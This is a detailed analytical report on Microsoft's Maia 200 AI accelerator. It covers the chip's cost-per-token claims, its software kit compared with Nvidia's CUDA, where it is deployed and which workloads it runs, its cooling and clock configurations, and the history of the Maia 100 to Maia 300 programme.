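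On the January call, Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan asked Hood whether Maia 200 would affect the gross margin on inference. Nadella answered instead, saying that Microsoft wanted its fleet to have the best total cost of ownership at any given time and would continue to use Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Neither executive gave a figure.

The published margins don't show an effect either. The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business fell from 67% in the quarter reported in January to 65% in the one reported in July, which Hood attributed partly to AI investment. Maia 200 could have saved money throughout that period, but the costs of the rest of the fleet would hide any savings.

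Software improvements make the 30% even harder to interpret. In January, Nadella reported a 50% increase in throughput for one of Microsoft's largest OpenAI workloads. In April there was a 40% improvement for the most-used models in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from a mix of software and hardware work. Both gains are larger than Maia 200's claimed advantage. If Microsoft measured its GPUs before such an improvement and Maia 200 after months of tuning, much of the 30% could be a difference in software. Maia's software could also have improved faster than the GPUs' software since January, which would make the figure too low now. Nadella was still using the same 30% in July.

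### What would settle the claim

Microsoft would need to name the baseline, including its software version, because a 30% advantage would be impressive over a well-tuned GB300 but not over an older GPU.

A cost-per-token test would also need to specify the model and its number format. Testing in FP8 would put the B300 at a disadvantage, and a small model without mixture-of-experts layers would avoid the traffic between Maia 200 trays. Prompt and answer lengths also matter because they determine the balance between prefill and decode.

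The comparison has to use the same latency target for both chips, and it needs more than one target because Maia 200 could be cheaper at 30 milliseconds per token and more expensive at 5. Microsoft could publish a curve of cost at several latencies. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) presents such results for named chips and models, including the cost per million tokens.

Finally, Microsoft would have to say whether it used the price it paid for the GPUs, how long it expects each chip to last, what utilization it assumed, and whether it included design and software costs. Its contracts with suppliers are probably confidential, but it could set the GPU's cost per token at 100 and publish Maia 200's cost relative to that. The same information would help readers judge Microsoft's tokens-per-watt claim for Maia 300.

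## The software tools and Nvidia's CUDA

Maia 200 can save Microsoft money only on models that run well on it, but developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs first. They use CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia released in 2007 and works only on its own chips. A CUDA programmer writes a kernel in an extended form of C++ as instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs them in thousands of threads at once.

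### Why customers stay with CUDA

The CUDA language is a small part of what keeps customers with Nvidia. Many PyTorch developers have never written a CUDA kernel, but they depend on CUDA through Nvidia's libraries. PyTorch passes matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, a library of tuned kernels, and exchanges between GPUs to NCCL. A rival chip needs an equivalent for every operation a model uses. If one is missing, an engineer has to write it before the model can run.

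Employers can also hire programmers who already know CUDA, and Nvidia's debuggers and profilers help programmers find why a kernel gives wrong results or runs slowly. Beginners can learn on an ordinary gaming card. CUDA programs usually keep working on later GPUs, because Nvidia's compiler can translate them into an intermediate language, PTX, which the driver on each computer then translates for the Nvidia chip in that computer. According to Techzine, no competitor has yet built a software ecosystem to rival CUDA, and this has caused a lot of promising hardware to fail.

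Even a company with Meta's resources finds it hard to move away from CUDA. Meta runs Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators, partly to avoid dependence on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on training models with AMD's GPUs and cites the long history of Nvidia-specific development as an obstacle. The paper has 58 authors, which is a crude measure of the effort involved. Moving to Maia 200 would probably be harder, because AMD's chips are much closer to Nvidia's in design and AMD's software deliberately imitates CUDA.

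Reuters' *Microsoft rolls out next generation of AI chips, aims at Nvidia's software* (2026) reported that the software tools Microsoft announced with Maia 200 "take aim at one of Nvidia's biggest competitive advantages with developers". Republic World (2026) singled out Triton, which has major contributions from OpenAI, and wrote that it handles the same tasks as CUDA.

Triton is a language and compiler for writing kernels, so it can replace one part of CUDA but not the libraries, debuggers or communication software. On Nvidia's GPUs, Triton's compiler produces PTX and relies on Nvidia's driver to run it.

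### What the development kit contains

Microsoft has modeled its kit on Nvidia's. A diagram of the Maia 100 software by Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) labels one library "cuBLAS-like" and another "NCCL-like". The kit for Maia 200 has these main parts:

| Part of the Maia kit | What it does | Rough Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch integration | Runs models written in PyTorch | PyTorch's CUDA support |
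| Kernel library | Supplies tuned versions of common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
| Triton compiler | Translates Triton kernels for Maia | Triton's Nvidia compiler |
| NPL | Lets experts control data movement and memory | CUDA C++, PTX |
| MCCL | Exchanges data between chips | NCCL |
| Simulator and cost calculator | Predict how code will run, without a chip | Developers usually test on a GPU |
| Debugger and profiler | Find errors and delays | CUDA-GDB, Nsight |
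| Quantization and validation suite | Converts models to narrower formats and checks them | Model Optimizer |

Most developers would start with PyTorch and the kernel library. Signal65 notes that a fairly small set of kernels accounts for much of a model's running time, so the library needn't be very large to be useful.

The Qwen test by Xu and colleagues at Microsoft used this route and is good evidence that an ordinary PyTorch model can run on the chip from end to end.

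The test called the kernels one at a time, which can waste time between them. Each pass through Qwen requires 197 matrix multiplications. If starting each one took an extra 2 microseconds, a figure chosen for illustration, a pass would take 0.4 milliseconds longer. Reading the weights and cache for a single request takes at least 2.15 milliseconds, so the delay would add about 18% to that minimum. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by fusing several steps into one kernel.

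Programmers use Maia 200's low-level language to control where data goes in SRAM, when the copy engines move it and which work runs in parallel. Dighe and Levin call it Nested Parallel Language, or NPL, while Xu and colleagues call it NEPAL and describe it as a simple language based on C++. Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, told Techzine that Maia 200 should have a useful life of four or five years. The effort of writing a kernel in NPL therefore has to be justified by at most that many years of use, or fewer if the models change sooner.

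MCCL, the communication library, may share some of its design with Microsoft's software for GPUs. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on MSCCL++, a GPU communication library, as their reference for MCCL.

The simulator lets programmers test code before they have a chip. Maia 200 should be easier to simulate accurately than a GPU, because it has no hardware cache and its performance is mostly deterministic. Microsoft modeled the system in detail during development and says AI models were running within days of the first packaged chips' arrival. Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement whether the cost calculator estimates processor time, money or both.

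The kit is also meant to make it easy to move models between different makers' accelerators. Dighe and Levin write that operators can also schedule and monitor work on Maia with the same tools they use for Azure's GPUs, without rewriting the software that assigns jobs to machines. But someone still has to supply a fast Maia kernel for every operation in those jobs.

### Attention, from PyTorch to the chip

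Attention compares a token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of other tokens and uses the scores to weight their values:

output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Here Q, K and V are the tables of queries, keys and values, Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the length of each query, which is 128 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A PyTorch developer can compute all of this with one call to `scaled_dot_product_attention`. PyTorch checks which device holds the data and calls the kernel registered for that device. If Microsoft's library has a suitable kernel, the developer has nothing more to do.

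If the model uses an unusual form of attention, the developer may have to write a kernel in Triton. A typical one takes a block of 128 queries and goes through the keys and values 128 at a time, so it never has to store the full table of scores. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, and the kernel doesn't have that sum until the end. For each query, it therefore keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum (s) and a running output (o), and updates them after each block:

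new m = the larger of old m and the largest score in the block

new s = old s × e^(old m − new m) + the sum of e^(score − new m)

new o = old o × e^(old m − new m) + the sum of e^(score − new m) × value

At the end, the kernel divides o by s. Suppose the first block has scores of 2 and 1, and the second has a score of 4. The running sum is 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37 after the first block and 1.37 × e^(−2) + 1 = 1.19 after the second. Calculating the sum from all three scores at once also gives 1.19.

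The programmer chooses this method and the block sizes, and Maia's compiler has to work out the rest:

- which tile processes which block of queries
- where each block of data goes in tile or cluster SRAM, and when new data can overwrite it
- which steps run on the tensor unit (the two multiplications) and which on the vector processor (the exponentials and corrections)
- which copy instructions and semaphores keep both units supplied.

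The placement of keys and values matters most for a long prompt. With 10,000 tokens, each of Qwen's 28 attention heads has 79 blocks of queries, and every block needs all of that head's keys and values, which fill 5.1 MB in BF16. If every block fetches them from HBM, one layer of the model reads 11.3 GB. This takes 1.6 milliseconds at full bandwidth, while the two multiplications take only 1.2 milliseconds at the chip's BF16 peak, so the tensor units would have to wait. (Both times fall by about half if each token attends only to earlier ones.)

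An expert who knows both the model and the chip could avoid nearly all of that traffic. Qwen's heads share four sets of keys and values, and Maia 200 has four clusters. In NPL, the expert could place one set in each cluster's SRAM and assign the seven heads that use it to that cluster's tiles. Each set would take up about a tenth of its cluster's SRAM. The chip would then read only 20 MB from HBM per layer, which would take about 3 microseconds.

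A good compiler might find the same arrangement, but Microsoft hasn't published how its Triton compiler handles this kind of kernel. Xu and colleagues explicitly leave the software stack out of their paper. On a GPU, the hardware cache would avoid many of the repeated reads without planning.

### How far Triton loosens CUDA's hold

Triton suits a chip like Maia 200 better than CUDA does. CUDA code describes what individual threads do, but Maia's tensor unit and copy engines have no threads and work on whole blocks of numbers. Triton code is also written in terms of blocks, so the compiler doesn't have to reconstruct them from thousands of small instructions.

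A lot of Triton code already exists. PyTorch's built-in compiler generates Triton kernels for GPUs, so many developers use Triton without learning it. OpenAI's involvement in Triton should also help Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models. When OpenAI writes a new kernel in Triton, Microsoft's engineers have a starting point that isn't tied to Nvidia's thread model.

Other chipmakers also support Triton, which gives developers more reason to use it. Qualcomm (2026) has released an open-source compiler that runs Triton kernels and PyTorch models on its Hexagon processors. The compiler is still an early preview, and its tutorial examples include GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

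Code that experts write for Nvidia's chips also becomes outdated quickly. Xu and colleagues count four successive FlashAttention papers, each adapting the method to new GPUs. Nvidia's stock of tuned code therefore loses value every few years, and writing a version for Maia is similar to the work of adapting code to new GPUs.

Triton's main weakness is that code can run on different chips without running fast on all of them. A block size that works well on an Nvidia GPU may leave Maia's tiles short of data, as the attention example shows. Even on Nvidia's chips, Triton code can be slower than code written by experts.

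Microsoft has become more cautious about what Triton can do. When it described the Maia 100 software, Microsoft wrote that AI hardware typically needs kernels written for the specific chip, but that Triton would give developers "complete portability". In August 2026, Xu and colleagues promised only "reasonable performance" from compilers, and recommended hand-written control programs for the highest efficiency.

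A slow kernel matters more when it accounts for more of a model's running time. Suppose Triton kernels would take 10% of the running time if they were as fast as expert code, and tuned library kernels take the rest. If the Triton kernels run at half that speed, the whole model takes 10% longer. If their share were 30%, the model would take 30% longer, enough to cancel a 30% advantage in performance per dollar that Microsoft had measured with tuned kernels.

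A start-up that couldn't accept the slower kernels would have to learn NPL, and its NPL code would work only on Maia. It would then depend on Microsoft instead of Nvidia, whose chips are at least available from many cloud companies.

Programmers who prefer to work with blocks don't have to leave Nvidia's platform either, since CUDA Tile lets them do so there.

### Kernels written by AI

Microsoft could also use AI to write the missing kernels. Kernel writing suits an AI coding system because a computer can check much of the work. The system writes a kernel, runs it, compares the output with that of a trusted version, measures how long it took and tries again.

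Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, ask whether a language model can replace the part of a compiler that optimizes code for a particular chip. They start from Triton kernels and use three Nvidia GPUs, the L40S, H100 and B200. They try this because that part of a compiler is expensive to build and maintain as chips, workloads and programming methods change. Microsoft faces the same expense with Maia, and it can't share the work with a large community of outside developers.

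Language models that write good code for Nvidia's chips won't necessarily do so for Maia, because they are trained on a great deal of public CUDA and Triton code but probably very little NPL. Microsoft can make up for some of this by giving a model internal documentation and examples, which outside developers may not have.

Automatic tests can also miss a race condition on Maia. If a generated kernel lacks a semaphore, the copy engine may still finish in time during the test, but the kernel could fail later when other traffic delays the copy. Testing therefore needs an analyzer for such errors as well as a comparison of outputs. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, because correct kernels that add numbers in different orders can round differently.

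If AI learns to write good kernels for any chip, Nvidia probably has the most to lose. Much of CUDA's advantage comes from years of skilled labor that rivals couldn't afford to repeat, and AI would make that labor cheaper. But Nvidia's programmers can use the same AI systems to improve their own kernels, so Maia's software could catch up with today's CUDA libraries and still trail the next version.

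### Who can use the tools

In January 2026, Microsoft invited developers, AI start-ups and academics to sign up for a preview of the kit. Microsoft mentioned the simulator in the invitation, but not access to actual chips. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported the same day that it wasn't clear when Azure customers would be able to use Maia servers.

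In February, Signal65 asked whether Microsoft would rent out Maia 200 directly or offer it mainly through managed services, where customers use a model and Microsoft picks the hardware. Wall told Techzine that organizations running AI workloads won't often think about running on Maia 200 specifically, because Azure will choose suitable hardware for them, which points to managed services. The development tools were still in preview at the time.

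The AI company Anthropic may become an exception. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) described early talks about renting servers with Microsoft-designed chips. The talks might not lead to an agreement. Anthropic's Claude models ran on Nvidia's GB300 when they became generally available on Azure in June, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026). A deal would show that a large AI company could work with Maia's software, but such a company can assign specialists to the job and would probably get help from Microsoft's engineers.

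As of early December 2026, Microsoft doesn't appear to have moved the kit out of preview or offered Maia 200 servers for general rent. No outside developer appears to have published an account of moving a model to the chip, so there is no published independent test of the claim that porting is easy. Developers who have tried the kit may have signed confidentiality agreements, so their silence is weak evidence about its quality.

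Two readers commented under Dighe and Levin's post. One welcomed the chip but said it still lacked support for PJRT, an interface that connects chips to JAX, Google's AI framework, and to other frameworks. PyTorch is the only framework mentioned in the kit's published feature list. The other reader, who was promoting a competing chip design, complained that managing memory through NPL would become a growing burden with long prompts. Neither said they had used the kit.

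Amazon has opened its tools further than Microsoft has. AWS (2026) moved NKI, its low-level language for Trainium, from beta to stable in April. The same release let developers see the source code of NKI's programming interfaces and added a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. Customers can rent Trainium servers, so an outside programmer can write a kernel, test it in the simulator, measure its performance on a real chip and publish the result. Microsoft would need to offer something similar before Maia could attract a community like CUDA's.

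### Microsoft's own use of CUDA

Microsoft can reduce its own dependence on CUDA without any such community. A Copilot request contains no CUDA code, so Microsoft can send it to any chip that runs the model well. Microsoft's engineers need to support only the models and operations that its services use. InfoQ reports that Microsoft plans to make the Maia family the primary inference system for its own products, with deployments growing from 2027.

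Customers who rent GPUs to run their own software have code, tools and employees that depend on CUDA, and moving Copilot to Maia doesn't change that. Some of them may switch to a finished model from Microsoft and stop writing kernels, which would reduce the number of CUDA users without adding Maia developers. For the rest, a Triton kernel makes it easier to leave Nvidia later, but it also runs on the Nvidia GPUs they already use.

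## Where the chip runs and what it runs

When Guthrie announced Maia 200 in January 2026, Microsoft had installed it only in Azure's US Central region, a group of data centers near Des Moines. In its launch post, Microsoft named US West 3, near Phoenix, Arizona, as the next site and listed the work planned for the chip. Guthrie gave an update in a second blog post on 12 October. *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026) and *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips...* (Times of Oman, 2026) both summarized the update, and the second article also covered a post by Nadella.

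| Plan in January 2026 | Status in the October reports |
|---|---|
| US West 3 near Phoenix | Deployment "across the United States", with no sites named |
| "Future regions" | Deployment in Europe and Australia, with no sites named |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | "OpenAI models" in production, with no versions named |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot in production, including features in Teams |
| Microsoft Foundry | Due by the end of 2026 |
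| Synthetic data and reinforcement learning for the Superintelligence team | Microsoft's own MAI models in production, with no mention of training |
| GitHub Copilot (not in the January plan) | Due by the end of 2026 |

### Sites and numbers

Microsoft expanded Maia 200 from one region in Iowa to three continents in less than nine months. Distance is one reason to put chips in Australia. Sydney is about 14,000 kilometers from Des Moines, and light in a glass fiber takes at least 140 milliseconds to make the round trip. That is nearly half of the 300 milliseconds that Microsoft's strictest target allows for the first token. Some customers also require their data to stay in their own part of the world.

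Times of Oman reports that Maia 200 is "being deployed" on the three continents, so it may not be live there yet. A deployment in a region could also mean one rack of 48 chips or a hundred racks.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many Maia 200 chips it has installed or how many megawatts they use. The commentary site Cloud Wars puts the number at "tens of thousands". Microsoft hasn't confirmed this, so it is at best a rough guide, but it is useful for a sense of scale. The previous estimate of 1,450 watts per chip, including supporting equipment, gives these totals:

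| Maia 200 chips | Racks of 48 | Full network domains | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 208 | 1.6 | 15 MW |
| 50,000 | 1,042 | 8.1 | 73 MW |
| 90,000 | 1,875 | 14.6 | 131 MW |

Even 131 megawatts would be small next to the several gigawatts of Maia chips that Microsoft plans to deploy starting in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

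Tens of thousands of chips would still be far more than a trial. In the earlier 70-billion-weight example, one chip produced about 1,600 tokens per second at the bandwidth Microsoft measured and 30 milliseconds per token. At that rate, 10,000 fully loaded chips would produce 1.4 trillion tokens per day. Xu and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that all the world's language models together generate at least 1.2 trillion per day. They call this estimate conservative, and the real total must be far higher if as few as 10,000 chips could exceed it.

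Microsoft has not broken its traffic down by chip, so readers can't calculate what share of its tokens Maia chips produce. Chip counts are a poor guide to that share, because a chip running a small model can produce many times as many tokens as one running a large model.

### Copilot and OpenAI's models

Microsoft has consistently said that the chip is in use. In August, Xu and colleagues described it as "in production in the fleet today", and in October Guthrie named Copilot, OpenAI's models and the MAI models as production workloads. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports that Microsoft uses the chip in production. But the October articles all draw on the same announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond Microsoft's own claims.

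In his launch post, Guthrie promised benefits for Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot but did not say that either was running on the chip. Some press reports went further, including TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator*, which reported at launch that Microsoft was already using the chip for both. Nine months later, Guthrie still listed Foundry as coming to the chip later. Microsoft may have tested Foundry on Maia in January, but a production launch then would be hard to reconcile with his October schedule.

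Developers use Foundry to call AI models from their own software. It is harder to serve than Copilot, for which Microsoft writes the model's instructions and chooses which model answers, so its engineers can tune the chip for a known mix of prompts. Foundry's customers send whatever prompts they like to a wide choice of models. Each model needs its own tuned kernels and accuracy checks, and a model that few customers use may not justify the effort. Foundry could meet Guthrie's end-of-December deadline with only a few popular models running on Maia.

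McCallion's account of the October post does not specify which "OpenAI models" it means. Microsoft named GPT-5.2 in January, and that model may well have been among the first. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in its own products, and Guthrie's statement would be true if they ran on Maia only there, so it does not establish that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on the chip.

The most specific evidence of production use comes from Nadella, who said in October that Maia 200 was delivering up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt across experiences in Teams and Copilot, according to Times of Oman. Microsoft could only have measured this by running those features on the chip. The figure is less informative about efficiency, because "up to" describes the best case and the comparison hardware is not named. It is also well above Microsoft's earlier figures of 1.4 times for the MAI models in July and the equivalent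 of 1.18 times in the August paper, though all three could be correct for different workloads.

Without knowing Maia's share of traffic, an investor also can't use the 1.7 figure to calculate how much electricity the chip saves overall. If Maia produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt, it uses 41% less electricity per token. The electricity for running Copilot's models would then fall by about 4% if Maia handled a tenth of Copilot's tokens, or 21% if it handled half.

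### Training data for Microsoft's own models

The Superintelligence team, which develops Microsoft's in-house models, was to use Maia 200 for two jobs that support training. Both are mostly inference, so they suit a chip not designed for training.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. Microsoft describes generating this data and then filtering it. Generating the text is decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. If a model does the filtering, it reads each candidate text and scores it, which is nearly all prefill and can therefore use the chip's fast FP8 and FP4 arithmetic.

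In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Maia 200 can generate the attempts. Other accelerators with faster BF16 arithmetic could then update the weights and send them to the Maia chips for the next round.

Because nobody is waiting for these answers, the chip can work on more of them at once. At the bandwidth in Microsoft's tests, the 70-billion-weight model could serve only 47 conversations at once under a limit of 30 milliseconds per token. Without that limit, the operator can raise the batch to 140. Each token then takes 54 milliseconds, but the chip's output rises from about 1,600 tokens per second to 2,600. Microsoft could also keep the chips busy by running these jobs at night, when fewer people use Copilot.

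It isn't clear how much Microsoft uses Maia 200 to produce training data. Guthrie's October list includes the MAI models, but answering users' questions is a different workload.

### Outside users

In a launch post reproduced by The Tech Outlook, Nadella wrote that Maia 200 joined Azure's other processors in "giving customers more options". TechRadar expected wider customer availability soon. Customers have so far gained little choice, because Azure picks the hardware for them.

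Anthropic might rent the chip directly, but its talks with Microsoft were still at an early stage in May. The production workloads that McCallion lists from Guthrie's October post don't include Anthropic's Claude models.

Outside developers may reach Maia through Foundry sooner than through any rental agreement. A developer who calls an OpenAI model through Foundry would pay for the tokens and never need Maia's programming tools. Such use would show that the chip can handle varied demand, but not that outside companies can write software for it.

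### Racks and cooling

Microsoft installs the chips in trays of four, with 12 trays and 48 chips in a rack. At 750 watts each, the chips in one rack can give off 36 kilowatts of heat, and the host processors, switches and power supplies add more.

Liquid carries that heat away from the chips. If the coolant warms by 10 °C as it passes through the rack, removing 36 kilowatts takes about 0.9 liters of water per second, or about 3,000 liters of air per second. Air cooling would need large heat sinks, and powerful fans to push that much air through narrow trays.

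In a data center with liquid cooling, Microsoft can connect the racks to the building's own supply. Xu and colleagues note that most data centers don't have one yet, so Microsoft also built a version with a heat exchanger unit. It works much like a car's radiator:

1. A pump sends cool liquid to the trays, where it absorbs heat from the chips.
2. The warm liquid flows to the heat exchanger unit.
3. Fans blow air from the room across the unit's fins, and the liquid cools down.
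4. The liquid returns to the trays in a closed loop, and the building's air conditioning removes the heat from the room.

The unit moves heat from the chips into the room's air, and the air conditioning then has to remove all of it. Ten racks would release at least 360 kilowatts at full load. An older building might have space for many more racks than its air conditioning can cool.

Even so, the option lets Microsoft use buildings it already has, which probably helped it expand quickly. Engineers also tested the cooling unit and the network before the first chips arrived. Microsoft says the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data center was less than half that of comparable AI infrastructure programs. It doesn't name those programs, and a fast first rack is weak evidence of how quickly later ones follow.

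The same flexibility makes the chip hard to detect from outside. Building permits and satellite images can reveal a new data center, its power supply and its cooling equipment, but they are much less useful for identifying the accelerators inside, because Maia 200 follows the same rack, power and mechanical standards as Azure's GPU systems. A heat exchanger unit in an existing building may leave no visible trace. Better evidence would come from supplier data, such as TSMC's production volumes, or from a customer with direct access to the servers. Reports about TSMC have so far focused on the next generation. Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output, targets 300,000 units* (2026), for example, describes talks about chips for delivery in 2027.

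### Working alongside Nvidia's and AMD's chips

Microsoft runs Maia 200 as part of a mixed fleet. In their January architecture post, Dighe and Levin of Microsoft argue for a portfolio of hardware because applications have different needs. An interactive assistant has to respond quickly, a job that summarizes thousands of documents needs a low cost per token, and advanced reasoning has to stay fast through long prompts and many steps.

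By this logic, Maia 200 suits ordinary Copilot conversations and processing large batches of documents. It would be a poor fit for training runs, work that needs BF16, or a service that promised a token every 5 milliseconds.

A chip can serve a request only if its HBM already holds the model's weights in a format the chip supports, and the software has kernels to run the model there. Microsoft therefore has to decide in advance how many copies of each model to keep on Maia and how many on GPUs. If demand for one model suddenly doubles, idle Maia chips that hold a different model can serve it only after they load its weights.

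Running the same model on several kinds of chips lets Microsoft send requests to GPUs while it repairs a Maia rack or corrects a faulty kernel. This makes it less risky to introduce a new chip in a product with many users. Users wouldn't necessarily notice a switch to GPUs, so Copilot's reliability doesn't prove that Maia is reliable.

If Maia runs a model in MXFP4 and a GPU runs the same model in FP8, rounding differences can change a token, and every later token may then differ too. Microsoft's engineers need to check that these differences don't make one chip's answers worse than the other's.

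Maia 200 connects to the control system that manages the rest of Azure. Microsoft says this connection covers security, diagnostics and performance data for each chip and rack. The chip protects all its SRAM and HBM with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let hardware detect and often repair a flipped bit. It can also check its memory for such errors on demand, according to Xu and colleagues. A full network domain has 1.3 million gigabytes of HBM, so errors that are very rare on one chip would be routine across the domain.

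### Separate settings for prefill and decode

Microsoft can also divide the work among Maia chips by giving them different clock speeds. Xu and colleagues describe two configurations, both with a high memory clock. The compute clock is high for prefill and lower for decode.

The decode setting saves power by slowing the clock, which allows the circuits to run at a lower voltage. A circuit's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. As an illustration, if a chip's compute circuits use 400 of its 750 watts, lowering their clock by 25% and their voltage by 10% cuts their power to 0.75 × 0.9² = 61%, or 243 watts. This saves 157 watts per chip, or 7.5 kilowatts for a rack of 48.

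Decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic speed unused. In theory, the batch of 140 requests in the first section needs only 14% of the tensor units' FP8 peak. An operator couldn't lower the clock that far, because softmax runs on the slower vector processors in the same clusters and would start to delay token generation.

The right mix of the two configurations depends on the traffic. Based on the estimate from Microsoft's measurements, prefill for a 10,000-token prompt on the 70-billion-weight model takes about 0.4 seconds of one chip's time. The KV cache for each such conversation is about 3.3 GB. At 56% of the memory bandwidth and 30 milliseconds per token, a decode chip can serve 14 of these conversations at once, producing about 470 tokens per second in total. A 500-token answer therefore takes up 1.1 seconds of the decode chip's time, so Microsoft would need two or three decode chips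 for each prefill chip, or about eleven with 2,000-token answers. If software improvements let the chip use its full bandwidth, the 500-token case would need only about one decode chip per prefill chip.

Amazon uses different chips for the two phases in its Trainium3SR system. Microsoft's approach is less specialized, since every Maia 200 has the same circuits and a decode chip still contains tensor units that it barely uses. But Microsoft can order and stock a single part, and it could presumably switch chips between roles when traffic changes. Xu and colleagues say the clock settings are chosen at deployment, but they don't say how often Microsoft changes them or how many chips run in each configuration.

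## The record of the Maia programme, from Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023. Maia 200 followed 26 months later, and Maia 300 less than nine months after that. The programme has sped up less than the announcement dates suggest, because Maia 200 was already running in Iowa when Guthrie presented it, but Microsoft doesn't plan to deploy Maia 300 until 2027.

| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
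|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Compute silicon | One 5-nanometer die | One 3-nanometer die | Four 2-nanometer chiplets |
| HBM capacity | 64 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Peak speed in the fastest format | 3 petaFLOPS (6-bit) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (4-bit) | Up to 36% above Maia 200 |
| Power per chip | 500 W, up to 700 W | 750 W | About 1,740 W with its share of the rack |

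The Maia 100 speeds come from the 2024 description by Xu and Ramakrishnan. The 36% is Peddie's figure and appears to be per chip.

### Maia 100

Microsoft presented Maia 100, code-named Athena, as a chip for both training and inference. *Microsoft Infrastructure* (Patel and Xie, 2023) reports that Microsoft was the last of the four largest US hyperscalers to unveil an AI accelerator, after Amazon, Google and Meta. Patel and Xie also judged that Microsoft was behind Google and Amazon in putting its own chips into data centers.

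Microsoft did have experience with chips. Patel and Xie recount that Microsoft had designed a processor called E2, with its own instruction set, and adapted Windows to run on it. Its Project Catapult used FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, to speed up Bing searches. Microsoft then worked with Intel on a custom FPGA, but problems at Intel forced it to scrap the chip.

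There is little evidence that Microsoft used Maia 100 much. It doesn't appear to have published how many chips it deployed or what share of its traffic they handled. In June 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the chip wasn't powering any of Microsoft's AI services. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the chip's specifications make it believable. Microsoft designed Maia 100 before ChatGPT made language models a mass product, and the chip has too little memory for them. A 70-billion-weight model in an 8-bit format needs 70 GB, so it doesn't fit on one chip. Nvidia's H100, which was already on the market, had 80 GB of memory and almost twice the memory bandwidth.

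For decode, a single Maia 200 is in effect equivalent to a server with four Maia 100 chips. That server had 256 GB of HBM and 7.2 TB/s of bandwidth, about the same as one Maia 200. Its four chips used 2,000 watts at their normal setting, compared with 750 watts for the newer chip.

Maia 200 kept Maia 100's use of software-managed memory, Ethernet links between chips and groups of four directly connected chips. A liquid-cooling cabinet called the "sidekick" stood beside Maia 100's racks. Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* explains that the cabinet let the company install the chips in its existing data centers. The heat exchanger unit later did the same for Maia 200.

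### What changed in Maia 200

Microsoft dropped its own number formats. Maia 100 used 6-bit and 9-bit formats that Microsoft had designed, so engineers had to convert every model for the chip. Microsoft helped write the industry's MX standard, but the Open Compute Project published it only in September 2023, too late for Maia 100, which Microsoft announced two months later. Maia 200 supports the standard, so it can run models that other companies release in the standard's MXFP4 format, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

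The designers also changed the balance between arithmetic and memory. BF16 speed rose from 0.8 to 1.27 petaFLOPS, a factor of 1.6, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 3.9. The ridge point, the number of operations per byte above which arithmetic becomes the limit, shows the effect:

| Chip | Format | Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
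| Maia 100 | 6-bit | 3,000 | 1.8 | 1,667 |
| Maia 200 | FP8 | 5,072 | 7 | 725 |
| Maia 300 | FP8 | Up to 6,900 | 18 | 383 |

The Maia 300 row is based on the assumption that the 36% increase applies to FP8. Decode performs few operations per byte, so a chip with a low ridge point leaves less of its arithmetic capacity idle. Microsoft has lowered the ridge point twice in a row, which fits its decision to concentrate on inference.

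Network bandwidth also grew. Each Maia 100 had 12 Ethernet ports of 50 GB/s. Nine connected to the other three chips in its server and three to switches, so only 150 of its 600 GB/s could leave the server. Maia 200 has 1,400 GB/s, of which 400 GB/s can leave its group of four chips. The share available outside the group barely changed, from 25% to 29%, so the weakness in all-to-all traffic that this causes was already present in Maia 100.

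### The Braga delay

Maia 200's code name was Braga. In June 2025 The Information reported that the chip was at least six months late and that mass production had moved from 2025 to 2026. It attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover. In July it reported that Microsoft would aim for less ambitious designs over the next few years to avoid further delays, and was considering an intermediate chip based on Braga for 2027.

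Microsoft had not publicly committed to a launch date, so the delay was relative to an internal plan. The company doesn't appear to have answered the reports in detail. The closest it came was its launch-day claim that the chip went from first silicon to first rack in less than half the time of comparable programs.

Both accounts can be true because they cover different periods. Microsoft counts from first silicon, when working chips come back from the factory. The design changes and staff shortages that The Information described would mostly delay a chip before that point.

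Microsoft has not published how long Maia 200 took to design or how long it then took to reach a rack, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a typical chip takes 30 months to design and another 14 to reach its first rack, for a total of 44. If Maia 200 took 36 months to design but reached a rack six months after first silicon, its total would be 42 months. It would be late against its own schedule but still two months faster than the typical chip.

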